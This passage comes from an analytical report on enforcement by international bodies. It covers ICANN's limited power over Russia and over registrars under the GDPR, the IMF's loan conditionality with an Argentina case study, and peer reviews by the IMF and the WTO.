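A month later the council that represents country-code registries answered a question from IANA about the policy's scope. Its chair wrote that the policy applies only when ISO's action leaves a code neither on the country list nor "exceptionally reserved" (Reynoso 2025). SU has been exceptionally reserved since 2008, apparently at the request of the .su registry. *The Soviet Union might be safe after all* (Murphy 2025) concludes that ICANN probably cannot start the process, and notes that this spares it a damaging confrontation with Russia.

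### When a contract collides with a law

Governments can also weaken ICANN's hold over companies by forbidding what its contracts require. For years those contracts required registrars to collect the contact details of everyone who registered a generic name and publish them in WHOIS, a public lookup service that police and trademark lawyers used heavily. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from 25 May 2018, allows companies to collect personal data only for specified purposes and only as far as necessary. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

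Shortly before that date, ICANN sharply cut what registrars had to publish but still required them to collect the data, as Mondaq's *GDPR v. WHOIS* explains. EPAG, a registrar in Bonn owned by the Canadian company Tucows, told ICANN that it would keep recording the domain name's holder but would stop asking for separate administrative and technical contacts. On the day the law took effect, ICANN asked a court in Bonn for an injunction to make EPAG collect those contacts.

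The Bonn court refused. According to MediaPost's *German Court Says GDPR Outweighs ICANN Need For Domain Data*, the court reasoned that the data could hardly be necessary, because customers had previously been able to register names without giving the extra contacts. It added that the contract requires registrars to obey applicable law. ICANN appealed to a higher court in Cologne, which found no urgent need for an injunction. Pinsent Masons' *ICANN loses injunction bid in dispute over WHOIS data in Germany* (2018) reports that ICANN argued in that case that missing contacts could delay action against online fraud. EPAG replied that this had not happened in practice, and ICANN did not dispute that. The Cologne court rejected a further plea in September, and ICANN (2018) stressed that the judges had still not ruled on how the GDPR applied to WHOIS.

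ICANN could have terminated its contract with EPAG, as it later did with Trustname. Instead it went to court, and said that it wanted help interpreting the law. Termination would have been hard to defend because EPAG was trying to obey its own country's law, as the contract required. Every other registrar with European customers faced the same conflict, so terminating contracts consistently could have removed much of the industry.

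ICANN eventually brought its contract closer to the law. Under a policy in force since August 2025, it no longer requires an administrative contact, and the technical contact is optional. Access to the remaining data is still in dispute, and CircleID's *Beyond Protocol and Policy* describes a project meant to help police and trademark owners get past the deadlock. The courts never settled whether EPAG was right about the GDPR, but the registrar cited public law, stopped collecting the data and kept its accreditation.

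### Who can give ICANN orders

For its first 18 years ICANN managed the root zone under arrangements with the US Department of Commerce, which had to approve each change before Verisign, an American company, published it. In theory the US government could have blocked a change or given the work to someone else. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance deepened other countries' distrust of this arrangement, and the United States let the contract lapse on 1 October 2016.

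No government has taken over that role. The companies, technical experts, user groups and governments that take part in ICANN can together reject its budget or remove its directors. A committee of governments advises the board but cannot command it. But ICANN remains a Californian corporation, subject to American courts and sanctions law.

People who believe that ICANN has broken its bylaws can take their complaint to outside arbitrators through the independent review process. The arbitrators' decisions have been binding since 2016. *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*, published by CircleID, argues that winning may still achieve little, because applicants for new domains have won such rulings without getting the domain. In the dispute over .africa, for example, a panel found in 2015 that ICANN had treated one applicant, DotConnectAfrica, unfairly. ICANN resumed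 evaluating the application, rejected it for lack of support from African governments, and gave the domain to a competitor.

The retailer Amazon did better. ICANN's board rejected its application for .amazon on the advice of governments, after Brazil and Peru objected. In 2017 a panel found that the board should have used its own judgement, and Amazon eventually got the domain. The review process is meant to check whether ICANN followed its rules, not to award domains, so applicants' mixed record does not show that it fails. But it does not cover disputes over the assignment of country-code domains, so Russia's registry could not have counted on it if ICANN had deleted .ru.

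A deeper criticism is that a private body with few democratic links makes decisions that affect everyone. Lischewski accepts that this is a problem but doubts that a UN body would solve it. She argues that ICANN publishes more of its deliberations and admits outsiders more readily than the UN, and that people harmed by the UN have found it very hard to hold it to account. She would rather give more groups a say in sensitive decisions than rely on a claim of neutrality. That might make a future refusal more widely accepted, but it would not give ICANN the authority to punish a state.

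### Russia's and China's preparations

A state that fears disconnection can build its own naming system. In 2020, Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, an American research group, set out two conditions for such a system to count as a separate root. Its list of top-level domains must differ from the one ICANN coordinates, since a copy would only be a mirror, and the country's networks must use it exclusively.

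A 2019 Russian law created a national domain name system that reproduces the global one. The official reason was the danger of being cut off from the root, according to Internet Society's *Russia's National DNS* (2023). All Russian network operators had to use the system from January 2021. Knodel (2021), in *Translation of directive to NOGs in Russia*, passed on a report that those who did not would be fined €5,000. The authorities have since tested several times whether the system would work with the country disconnected, according to Jamestown's *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control*.

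The system is also useful for censorship. The Insider's *Russia uses new website blocking method* reports that activists checked 50 websites in February 2026 and found that 13 had no entry in it. These included YouTube, and people whose providers relied on the system saw a message that the site did not exist. *YouTube, WhatsApp blocked in Russia* (Strelnikov, 2026) lists the BBC and the German broadcaster DW among the missing names. These deletions affect individual sites below .com and other top-level domains, so they do not create a rival root by Mueller's definition. But the same system could serve a different root zone if the government ordered it.

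Russia still benefits from being in the common root. Meduza's *Russia could soon make some blocked websites disappear worldwide* (2026) describes draft rules that would let the digital ministry, with the security service's approval, set requirements for registrars of .ru, .рф and .su. Registrars would have to suspend domain names immediately when the internet censor or the security agencies ordered it. An ordinary Russian block works only inside the country, but a suspended name stops working everywhere, because resolvers worldwide find .ru through the root zone that ICANN coordinates. ICANN's neutrality therefore also protects a tool of Russian censorship.

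China has mainly invested in its connection to the common root. *补齐互联网底层产业发展短板，四部门作出新部署* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a guideline issued by four government agencies in July 2026 calls for more servers for .cn and better mirrors of the root servers inside China. The guideline also seeks a secure supply of internet resources. Mirrors keep lookups working if foreign links fail, but they hold the same list as the common root. *Investigating Deployment Issues of DNS Root Server Instances from a China-wide View* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) documents that some Chinese networks also run unauthorised root servers that intercept their users' queries. TechNode's *China sets 2030 target for next-generation internet infrastructure* (2026) reports that the guideline also asks for research on distributed identifiers. These might one day reduce dependence on domain names.

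Mueller offered a $500 bet that China would not launch a separate root by 2030 and recruit Russia and others to it, and so far the evidence favours him. He argued that China can already block what it dislikes without giving up the compatibility its businesses rely on, and that Russia would hardly want to depend on a Chinese root.

### A sanction that wears out

ICANN's technical leverage depends on nearly everyone using the same root zone, and they use it partly because they don't expect to lose their place in it. A sanction could change that expectation. Suppose, for illustration, that a backup naming system would cost a state 10, and that the state would lose 500 if disconnected without the backup and 100 with it. The backup would reduce the loss by 400, so it is worth building if the state puts the chance of disconnection above 2.5 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 1 per cent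 will not build it, but it will if ICANN disconnects another country and its estimate rises to 5 per cent. ICANN could then threaten that state with a loss of only 100 instead of 500.

In the p × q × L test, using the sanction raises q, the chance that a penalty follows, but lowers L for everyone who prepares for it. The fall in L hardly matters when the target is a registrar, because a company with a few thousand customers can't get the world's resolvers to use another root. A large state can at least order its own network operators to use one.

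Russia's conduct supports only part of this argument. It prepared for disconnection before anyone had asked ICANN to disconnect it, so a government may act on the possibility alone. ICANN's refusal did not reverse the policy. Russia also wanted more control over what its citizens read, and nobody can tell how much it would have built for that purpose alone. The response to private sanctions is a smaller piece of evidence for the argument. Soon after the invasion, the American registrar Namecheap told its Russian customers to move their domains elsewhere by 6 March 2022. The Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ, in *ICANN: “The workings of the Internet are not politicized”* (2022), then advised owners of Russian domains who used foreign hosting and email services to move to servers under Russian jurisdiction.

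A simpler explanation of the refusal is that ICANN had no authority to do what Ukraine asked. Domain Incite thought the request rested on a misunderstanding of ICANN's powers, and described ICANN's grasp on the powers it does have as "tenuous". If ICANN lacked the authority, Marby had no choice to make, and the episode is weak evidence on whether an organisation with clear authority to disconnect a state would be wise to hold back.

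An American case comes closer to testing that. Victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran tried to seize its domain, .ir, through ICANN. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington assumed for the sake of argument that the law allowed such a seizure. It still refused to permit one, because of the harm to others who relied on .ir and to the stability of the naming system.

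## The IMF as lender: conditions attached to money

Unlike ICANN, which had no policy authorising it to punish Russia, the IMF has authority to penalise its borrowers. Conditionality lets it stop paying out a loan if the government doesn't carry out the agreed policies. Nahida (2026), writing for the charity Christian Aid, counts 86 countries that owed the IMF money in October 2025. The IMF also reviews the policies of members that don't borrow, but it has no money to withhold from them.

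### From request to payment

A government usually turns to the IMF when it is running short of the foreign currency it needs to pay for imports and repay foreign debts. IMF staff study its accounts and negotiate a programme of policies with the finance ministry and the central bank. The government sets out the programme in a letter of intent, which makes it formally the government's own plan. The loan begins when the IMF's Executive Board approves it. The Board has 25 directors, who together represent all member countries.

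The IMF pays out most of the money in instalments and attaches four kinds of condition to them. The four kinds differ in what happens when a government does not meet a condition.

| Condition | What it asks for | If the government misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior action | A step before the Board approves a loan or completes a review | The Board normally waits |
| Quantitative performance criterion | A measurable target, such as a minimum level of reserves | No payment unless the Board grants a waiver |
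| Indicative target | A number that helps staff track progress | Staff weigh it in the review, and no waiver is needed |
| Structural benchmark | A reform, such as a restructuring plan for banks | Staff weigh it in the review, and no waiver is needed |

Under guidelines it adopted in 2002, the IMF should normally keep conditions within its core areas, which include budgets, monetary policy, exchange rates and the financial system. Staff can set conditions outside these areas, but they may have to explain in more detail why a measure is critical.

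In the spring of 2026, Sri Lanka had to complete prior actions before the IMF would release its next loan instalment. Daily FT's *IMF completes EFF reviews, commends Sri Lanka, pushes reforms* (2026) reports that the government's agreement with IMF staff depended on Sri Lanka first restoring electricity and fuel prices to levels that covered costs. The agreement also depended on progress in restructuring the country's debts. The Board completed the review on 27 May, and the IMF released about $695 million (IMF, 2026).

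Reviews are usually every three or six months. When a government has missed a performance criterion, the Board can grant a waiver if it believes the programme will still succeed, for example because the miss was small or temporary, or because the government has since corrected its policies. The Board can also change the targets for the next review. If staff and the government can't agree on what to do, the review isn't completed and the IMF doesn't release the money. Most suspensions happen this way, without a formal decision to punish. Some programmes later resume, while others lapse or are replaced by a new loan.

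### What a borrower stands to lose

How much a government fears losing an IMF payment depends on where else it could borrow. Suppose it needs $10 billion for a year and the IMF charges 5 per cent. If private investors would charge 6 per cent, losing the IMF's money would cost the government $100 million. If they would charge 15 per cent, it would cost $1 billion. If they won't lend at all, the government has to cut imports such as fuel and medicine, or default on its debts. In the p × q × L test, L is therefore large for a government that can't borrow from private investors and close to zero for one they trust.

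L also includes money from other lenders. The World Bank, regional development banks and friendly governments often wait for the IMF's approval before they pay, and creditors renegotiating a country's debts usually want an IMF programme in place. If a failed review holds up a $1 billion IMF instalment and $2 billion from other lenders, the government is short $3 billion, three times what the IMF withheld. The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) found that in IMF programmes for low-income countries, other official lenders provided more money than the IMF.

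Private lenders' reactions to an IMF programme are harder to predict. In October 2026 the IMF (2026) cited Pakistan's improved credit ratings and its return to international markets as signs that its policies had become more credible. But the IMF was judging its own programme, and the money alone would have made Pakistan look safer. In *Stigma or Cushion?*, Gehring and Lang (2020) examined how IMF programmes affected creditworthiness, using data on 100 countries between 1987 and 2013. IMF borrowers have worse credit ratings than other countries, but governments usually borrow from the IMF when they are already in trouble. Once Gehring and Lang had allowed for this, the harmful effect disappeared, and programmes seemed to protect a country's creditworthiness. A very large IMF loan may do less to reassure investors, because governments customarily repay the IMF before bondholders.

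### How often borrowers keep their promises

Older records suggest that IMF programmes often broke down. Mussa and Savastano (1999), in *The IMF Approach to Economic Stabilization*, found that more than a third of programmes between 1973 and 1997 paid out less than half of the agreed money, though some borrowers had recovered early and didn't need the rest. Ivanova and colleagues (2003), in *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?*, examined 170 programmes from the 1990s and classed about 44 per cent as permanently interrupted. Domestic politics, such as powerful special interests in parliament, predicted these failures much better than the programmes' conditions or the effort IMF staff put in.

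The compliance rates in the IMF's 2018 review are more encouraging, but the review acknowledges that they are biased upwards because its database leaves out programme reviews that the Board never completed. The 2018 review covers 133 programmes that were running between September 2011 and the end of 2017. Governments met about 90 per cent of the quantitative criteria and 80 per cent of the structural conditions, counting reforms completed late. If a government met all ten criteria in each of the first two reviews of a six-review programme and then abandoned it, the database would show a success rate of 100 per cent. The 2018 review also finds that a larger share of programmes went off track than in the previous review period.

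High compliance can also reflect the way the IMF wrote the condition. Most programmes with monetary conditions set a limit on some measure of the money supply, and governments kept within these limits 83 to 85 per cent of the time. A newer kind of condition requires the central bank to consult the IMF if inflation leaves an agreed range. Governments met these conditions 99 or 100 per cent of the time, yet inflation forecasts were about equally inaccurate under both kinds. Countries with stronger central banks tended to get the newer kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the condition itself. It is still a reason not to treat a rise in compliance as proof that governments changed their conduct.

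The number of waivers is also an unreliable measure of how borrowers behave. Until 2009, some structural reforms were formal performance criteria, so a government that missed one needed a waiver. In a 2005 review, the IMF noted that permanent interruptions had become rarer but that waivers for these criteria had not, and had even increased in some programmes. It later abolished these criteria, a change that the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018) counts among the most notable of the decade. Structural reforms are now benchmarks, which need no waiver, so a fall in waivers since then would not show that borrowers behave better.

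The 2018 review had enough data to score only 78 programmes, and judged about three-quarters of them at least partly successful. Programmes that completed their reviews did best. Meeting the conditions may have helped, or governments that were going to recover anyway may have found the conditions easier to meet.

The Board concluded a newer review in September 2026. The IMF staff presentation *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025) had set the review's scope as 132 programmes approved from 2018 to 2024. According to Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable*, the Board found that many countries had rebuilt their financial reserves, but that repeated shocks and implementation failures had kept others from recovering. The IMF now plans systematic assessments at the end of each programme. If these assessments include abandoned programmes,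 they could fill the gap in the compliance figures.

### Do the programmes help?

Countries in IMF programmes tend to grow slowly, but most were already in crisis when they asked for help. *The IMF and Economic Development* (Vreeland, 2003) argues that correcting for the crisis isn't enough to isolate the programmes' effect on growth, because governments also borrow for political reasons. Uruguay entered a programme in 1990 although its foreign reserves were healthy. Vreeland argues that its president wanted the IMF's backing for unpopular spending cuts. Such a government may also be unusually determined to reform, which economic statistics don't record and which could affect growth whether or not the IMF lends.

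Przeworski and Vreeland (2000), in *The Effect of IMF Programs on Economic Growth*, modelled both the government's and the IMF's decisions to sign, and used the results to correct for such hidden traits. They estimated that a programme lowered annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points while it lasted. Growth picked up after countries left, but only to the rate they would have had without the IMF.

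In *IMF and Economic Growth*, Dreher (2006) separated three things that other studies had combined: being in a programme, receiving money and complying with conditions. Using data on 98 countries from 1970 to 2000, he found that programmes reduced growth. The money had no clear effect, and there was weak evidence that compliance reduced the harm. Dreher had to infer compliance largely from how much of the loan a country drew. This is a rough guide, since a country may stop drawing because it has recovered, and the IMF may keep paying a country that has not met the conditions.

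These estimates depend on statistical corrections that other economists dispute, and they mostly describe programmes from before 2000. The evidence from that period gives little support to the claim that conditions reliably produce growth. It is less informative about whether conditions lead governments to adopt the policies the IMF asks for, which can happen even if the policies are bad.

In *IMF Conditionality and Development Policy Space, 1985–2014*, Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King (2016) extracted 55,465 conditions for 131 countries from the IMF's loan documents. They found that the number of conditions had been rising again since 2008, although the IMF had said it was asking for fewer and less intrusive reforms. Labour and social reforms that the IMF claimed to have given up had also returned. The IMF's evaluators saw some progress in cutting back structural conditions over roughly the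 same decade, but the 2018 review also records a marked increase in their number. The number of conditions is not enough to judge how demanding a programme is, because one condition might require a report and another the closure of a state bank.

### When the IMF doesn't want to stop paying

The IMF may hesitate to stop a loan because doing so can deepen the crisis that the loan was supposed to end, spread it to neighbouring countries, and leave the borrower unable to repay the IMF. A government that knows this may expect a waiver and take its own promises less seriously. In the p × q × L test, p (the chance of detecting a breach) is high because staff inspect the accounts every few months, but q (the chance of punishing it) may be low.

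The IMF's threat to withhold money also weakens with each instalment, because less remains to be paid. If a government receives 60 per cent of the money on the first day, as sometimes happens in a severe crisis, the IMF can withhold only the other 40 per cent to enforce several years of promises.

Some borrowers also have powerful allies. Stone (2002), in *Lending Credibility*, studied the former communist countries in the 1990s and found that suspensions were shorter for those that received more American aid. Russia was the most prominent case. In early 1996, a few months before a presidential election that Western governments wanted Boris Yeltsin to win, the IMF approved a loan of about $10 billion. In Stone's account, conditions still helped to bring down inflation in countries where governments and investors believed that the IMF would enforce them.

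Stone (2004) repeated the analysis in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, using monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. The IMF again resumed payments sooner to countries with influence in Washington, London or Paris, which he measured by American aid and by ties such as membership of postcolonial organisations. He blames the poor record of African programmes partly on this weak enforcement.

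Aid is an imperfect measure of favour, because donors may give more to countries that are in deeper trouble or that reform faster. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland avoided this problem by studying the ten temporary seats on the UN Security Council. Countries hold these seats for two years and can't be re-elected immediately, and several regions rotate them by custom, so winning one has little to do with the state of a country's economy. But a seat gives a government a vote that the United States and its allies may want.

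*Global Horse Trading* (2009) covers 191 countries between 1951 and 2004 and finds that temporary members of the UN Security Council were more likely to be in IMF programmes, though their loans were no larger. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), by the same authors, compares 314 loans to 101 countries from 1992 to 2008 and finds that temporary members had about 30 per cent fewer conditions. Its design is stronger than Stone's, but it measures the number of conditions rather than how strictly the IMF enforces them. Together, the studies make it hard to attribute the pattern to chance. A brief from Boston University, *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, also lists a lack of even-handedness among the IMF's main faults. The IMF's 2018 review reports that most people involved see its programmes as even-handed, though some have concerns, but a survey of impressions is weak evidence against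 data on actual loans.

### Votes in proportion to money

The IMF's voting rules help explain how a large shareholder could get its friends better treatment. Each member's votes depend mostly on its quota, the amount of capital it subscribes, which roughly follows the size of its economy. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes. Amending the IMF's treaty or changing the quotas takes 85 per cent, so the United States is the only country that can block either on its own. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes weighted voting as a trade-off in which powerful states join more readily but weaker ones run a greater risk of exploitation.

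The veto doesn't cover loans or waivers, which the Board can approve by a simple majority. The Board seldom takes a formal vote, because directors try to reach consensus. American influence over lending is therefore mostly informal. Staff have little reason to propose a suspension that the United States, Japan and the large European members will oppose.

The veto still matters indirectly, since quotas are the foundation of the IMF's lending capacity. In 2010 its members agreed to double them and to shift some votes to emerging economies, but the other members had to wait until December 2015 for the United States Congress to approve the change. An organisation that needs a member's consent for its own funding will probably listen to that member about other things, though this is an inference. The studies of favouritism show who got better treatment but can't show which conversation or vote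 produced it.

### Argentina, 2018 to 2026

Argentina has had three IMF programmes since 2018, under governments of very different politics.

| Approved | Size | Paid out | Main demands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | $50 billion, later about $57 billion | About $44 billion | Balanced budget before interest by 2019; no growth in central bank money | Stopped after the fourth review |
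| March 2022 | About $44 billion | About $41 billion | Smaller deficits; less money-printing; more reserves | Eight reviews, several with waivers |
| April 2025 | $20 billion | About $15.8 billion by May 2026 | Budget targets; more reserves; a more flexible exchange rate | Reserves targets missed twice, with waivers both times |

The IMF's 2018 loan to Argentina was the largest in its history. President Mauricio Macri's government asked for it after investors stopped refinancing the country's debts and the peso fell sharply. The IMF's Board completed four reviews in just over a year. In August 2019 Macri lost a nationwide primary by a wide margin, the peso plunged, and his government soon introduced currency controls. The IMF, which had by then paid out more than three-quarters of the money, never completed the fifth review. In its own evaluation in 2021, the IMF concluded that the programme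 had not achieved its objectives.

Argentina couldn't repay its 2018 IMF loan on schedule, so the IMF lent to it again in 2022, mainly to refinance that loan. The IMF's list of documents shows that the government requested waivers at the third review in December 2022 and the fourth in spring 2023. A severe drought then cut farm exports. The economy minister, Sergio Massa, was running for president, and the government missed key mid-2023 targets. It kept up its payments to the IMF partly with Chinese currency and a loan from Qatar. In August the Board granted further waivers and released $7.5 billion. An earlier study by Dreher found that IMF programmes break down more often before elections, and Argentina fits this pattern except that the IMF kept lending.

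Javier Milei won that election and cut public spending hard. His government agreed the third programme in April 2025 and received $12 billion, 60 per cent of the total, almost at once. By the first review it had missed its target for foreign reserves, but the Board completed the review in July and the IMF (2025) released another $2 billion. The IMF's *First Review Under the Extended Arrangement Under the Extended Fund Facility* (2025) records requests for a waiver, a new payment schedule and modified targets.

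The next miss was larger, with reserves $10 billion below target at the end of 2025, according to Buenos Aires Herald's *IMF pushes for tax reform and faster reserve buildup* (2026). That shortfall was half the size of the original loan. The IMF's *Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) attributes it to Argentines rushing to buy dollars before the October midterm elections. The US Treasury also provided a $20 billion currency swap line that October, which gave Argentina a source of dollars besides the IMF.

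The miss was too large to count as minor, so the case for a waiver rested on what the government did afterwards. The central bank had begun buying dollars daily and had bought about $7.5 billion since the start of 2026. In May the Board granted the waiver, changed the June targets to account for the earlier shortfall, and released about $1 billion. The IMF called implementation "strong" in its announcement, while the summary of the directors' discussion in the same document described performance until the end of 2025 as "mixed".

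Argentina's record on its budget was much better, but the budget targets asked for little that Milei didn't already want. The government had a surplus before interest payments of 1.8 per cent of GDP in 2024, the year before the programme began, and 1.4 per cent in 2025. The goal for 2026 was originally 2.2 per cent, but *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IMF and the government lowered it to 1.4 per cent before the third review. The budget targets therefore had little depth, and lowering the 2026 goal reduced it further when it might have started to matter. Milei's government missed the reserves targets, which had more depth because buying dollars would have weakened the peso when he wanted it strong to hold down inflation.

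The latest evidence is more favourable to the IMF. Arbia (2026) reports in *Cómo seguirá el acuerdo con el FMI luego de la aprobación* that Argentina met its budget and reserves targets for the third review. The central bank bought nearly $16 billion for its reserves between the start of the year and late October, according to 24EcoNews' *IMF approves Argentina disbursement as political doubts eclipse macro gains* (2026). IMF staff agreed to a payment of about $900 million, and The Rio Times' *IMF and Argentina Agree on Four Measures* (2026) expected the Board to vote on it in early December.

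The IMF has its own reasons to help Argentina avoid default. By April 2026 Argentina owed it more than $57 billion, or 34.5 per cent of all the IMF's outstanding loans (MercoPress, 2026), so a default would damage the IMF itself. The IMF's rules for exceptionally large loans are supposed to limit this danger. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *2025 IEO Annual Report* (2025), these rules are better than the case-by-case approach they replaced but still have gaps.

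### Whose programme, and who pays for it

Argentina's budget illustrates a wider problem with conditions. A condition adds little if a government already wants the policy, and a government that doesn't want it may drop it once the money has arrived. IMF staff call a government's commitment to its programme "ownership", and critics argue that long lists of outside demands weaken it. Dreher's 2009 survey of the research found no evidence that conditions strengthen ownership or make programmes more likely to succeed. Conditions may still help where a government is divided, as Vreeland's account of Uruguay suggests, because they give reformers outside support.

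The IMF replies that borrowers are mainly responsible for designing their programmes, and that conditions protect its money so that other members can borrow later. Its 2018 review recommends building programmes around a country's own reform plans.

The other complaint is about welfare. *The Economics of the Democratic Deficit* (Lang, 2021) found that IMF programmes increased income inequality, mainly because poor people lost income. *Adjustment without Accumulation* (Rinner, Gallagher and Ray, 2026) summarises the wider research as finding limited economic success and social effects that range from ambiguous to negative.

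In the IMF's defence, a country that has run out of foreign currency must cut back with or without a loan, and the loan lets it do so more gradually. The 2018 review also found that programmes generally protected social spending as a share of GDP, although this still allows spending to fall when the economy shrinks. Growth fell short of the IMF's forecasts by slightly more than one percentage point in the short run, and staff had underestimated how much the cuts would slow the economy.

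In 2026, the Board's directors disagreed about how fast those cuts should be made. Most supported early cuts where necessary and feasible, but several warned against recommending them generally, especially for poor and conflict-affected countries. Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era"* (2026) called the outcome a return to "failed shock therapy", though it welcomed the Board's recognition that programmes should consider who bears the burden. Slower cuts would spare people some hardship, but they would usually require larger loans, which would give the IMF more to lose if it stopped paying out.

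## Peer review without penalties: IMF consultations and WTO trade policy reviews

The IMF reviews the economic policies of all its members, including the majority that owe it nothing, through Article IV consultations, named after the part of its treaty that requires them. The WTO reviews its members' trade policies through a similar procedure, the Trade Policy Review. Neither organisation can punish a government for ignoring a review. If the reviews change policy, they do so by persuading officials or through the reactions of outsiders who learn of the findings, so they are useful for studying the effects of reputation.

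### Inside an Article IV consultation

Consultations normally take place every 12 months, or up to 24 months apart for countries in an IMF programme. The IMF's *Guidance Note for Surveillance Under Article IV Consultations* (2022) sets out the steps. The staff responsible for a country first write an internal note on the advice they intend to give. Other departments check it, partly to ensure the IMF treats similar countries alike. The team then meets the country's officials, businesses and civil society groups, and ends the visit with a short statement of its main findings.

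Staff then write a report that gives their assessment and the government's views. They may check tables and facts with the government, but they must not show it the draft or negotiate the wording. The report goes to the Executive Board, which usually meets to discuss it within 65 days of the end of the talks. The director who represents the country submits a statement, the other directors discuss the country's policies and question the staff, and the chair sums up their views. The IMF regards this meeting as the peer review, since the directors speak for other member governments.

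IMF members have a legal duty to hold consultations but do not have to take the advice. Governments also have a say in what the IMF publishes. The IMF presumes that it will publish the staff report, but it needs the government's consent, and the government can ask it to delete market-sensitive passages first. A government that expects a damaging report can therefore keep it private, though investors may draw their own conclusions from that. A government that avoids the consultation altogether has less control over what becomes public, because every six months the IMF publishes a list of members whose consultations are at least 18 months overdue.

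### Inside a Trade Policy Review

The WTO reviews its largest traders most often. According to the WTO, the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom face a review every three years, the next 16 members every five years and the rest every seven.

The government under review writes a policy statement, and the WTO's staff, the Secretariat, writes a longer report on its own responsibility. All WTO members can attend the review meeting and question the government. A discussant, usually an official from another member who speaks in a personal capacity, opens the debate. The WTO then publishes the statement, the report and the minutes without needing the government's consent.

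Trade policy reviews began in 1989, before the WTO existed. The WTO (2017) counted 452 reviews by the end of 2016, covering 153 of its 164 members. Under an annex to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, the reviews are meant to improve adherence to trade rules through greater transparency and are not intended as a basis for enforcing obligations or settling disputes.

### Do governments take notice?

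The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy* (2025) covers 2008 to 2023. Over that period, IMF staff consistently told governments to reduce their deficits over the medium term, yet the risks from public debt kept growing. This doesn't prove that governments ignored the advice, because debts might have grown faster without it, and the IMF itself urged governments to support their economies during the financial crisis and the pandemic.

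The evaluators also found that staff reports didn't always state clearly whether a government should tighten or loosen its budget. Some reports explained their targets poorly, which led to suspicions that the IMF treated countries unequally. When advice is unclear, it's hard to tell whether a government followed it, and newspapers and bondholders have little to hold against one that didn't.

A 2013 evaluation by the same office had found that officials in large advanced economies were the most indifferent to the IMF's advice, and that those in Asia, Latin America and large emerging economies were the most sceptical. The problem persists. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that the IMF's current review of its surveillance still lists "traction", which includes influence on policymaking, as a core objective. The think tank also believes the IMF's candid country reports rarely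 get the recognition they deserve.

Martin Edwards, a political scientist, summarises his research on both procedures in the Scholars Strategy Network's *How to Make Oversight by International Institutions More Effective in National Debates*. He found little trace of the IMF's advice in Congress, White House statements or the press during the 2011 dispute over the US debt ceiling. But financial markets react to the IMF's findings, and governments work to keep its reports from being too critical. Edwards finds that larger countries have more influence over IMF reviews, but that this has only a small effect on borrowing costs. He finds no sign that the WTO favours them.

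A market reaction shows that investors read the reports, but not that governments change policy in response. Edwards finds that governments are less likely to impose trade restrictions in the years before a WTO review, which is closer to a test of whether reputation affects policy. The selection problem is smaller here than in most research on international organisations, because a country's share of world trade determines how often the WTO reviews it, so its government can't easily pick a convenient date.

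Part of the effect could still be delay, since a government that expects a review in 2027 might wait until 2028 to impose a new restriction. Edwards does not quantify the effect in this summary. Fear of penalties may also contribute, because a review can alert other members to a measure, and they can then gather their own evidence and bring a formal WTO complaint.

### Article VIII as a test of reputation

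Researchers have tested the effect of reputation more precisely with Article VIII, in which IMF members promise not to restrict current payments. They can observe each year whether a country has restrictions. The IMF offers no reward for accepting the article, and it has rarely used its power to bar violators from borrowing. A government also can't withdraw the promise when it becomes inconvenient.

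Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argues that traders and investors enforce the promise. The promise sets a clear standard, regular consultations show whether the government meets it, and a breach gives them grounds for complaint. She compared signatories with other members in the data that von Stein later reused, controlling for economic growth, trade shocks, the balance of payments, reserves, IMF borrowing and the time since the last restriction. In a typical comparison, the chance of restrictions was 87 per cent for a country that hadn't signed and 69 per cent for an otherwise identical signatory. The gap was widest about two years after a country's last restriction, when she thinks a government is still trying to win back trust.

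Other results in the study fit this explanation. Signatories broke the promise more often when their neighbours also restricted payments, perhaps because investors compare similar countries and can't punish all of them. Countries that borrowed from the IMF had more restrictions, so IMF pressure is unlikely to explain why signatories kept the promise. A signatory with a strong reputation for the rule of law was 45 percentage points less likely to break the promise than one with a weak reputation, while democracy made no difference. Simmons infers that governments known for respecting contracts have more to lose. But they may also keep promises out of habit or conviction, which would produce the same pattern.

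Some governments restricted payments for decades despite having promised not to. The Dominican Republic did so in all 31 years from 1967 to 1997, although the IMF's Board may have approved some of the restrictions.

Von Stein replies that the IMF used its consultations to screen potential signatories. To separate screening from the effect of the promise, she estimated three equations together: one for which states sign, one for when signatories restrict payments, and one for when non-signatories do.

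If a hidden trait such as liberal conviction makes a government both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, the unexplained part of the equation for signing will be negatively correlated with the unexplained part of the equation for restrictions. Von Stein estimated this correlation at −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. She then calculated how the average non-signatory would have behaved if it had signed, and found that signing made a difference only in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions.

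In her account, investors still learn something when a government signs, because an insincere government wouldn't go to the trouble of qualifying. They learn it from what the government did before signing, so her explanation doesn't depend on the government fearing for its reputation later.

In their rejoinder, Simmons and Hopkins found a technical fault in this model. Von Stein had included a variable marking the years after signature, which by definition identifies states that have signed, and the method cannot produce valid estimates with such a variable. Simmons and Hopkins instead looked for real comparison cases. For each of 66 signatories, they took the four years before signature, the year of signature and the year after. They searched 1,634 other six-year periods for one with the same record of restrictions and similar economic conditions. They also matched countries on openness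 to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, as signs of the political will that von Stein had treated as hidden.

They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66. In the year after signature, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1 points. Matching also can't correct for unmeasured traits, which were von Stein's main concern.

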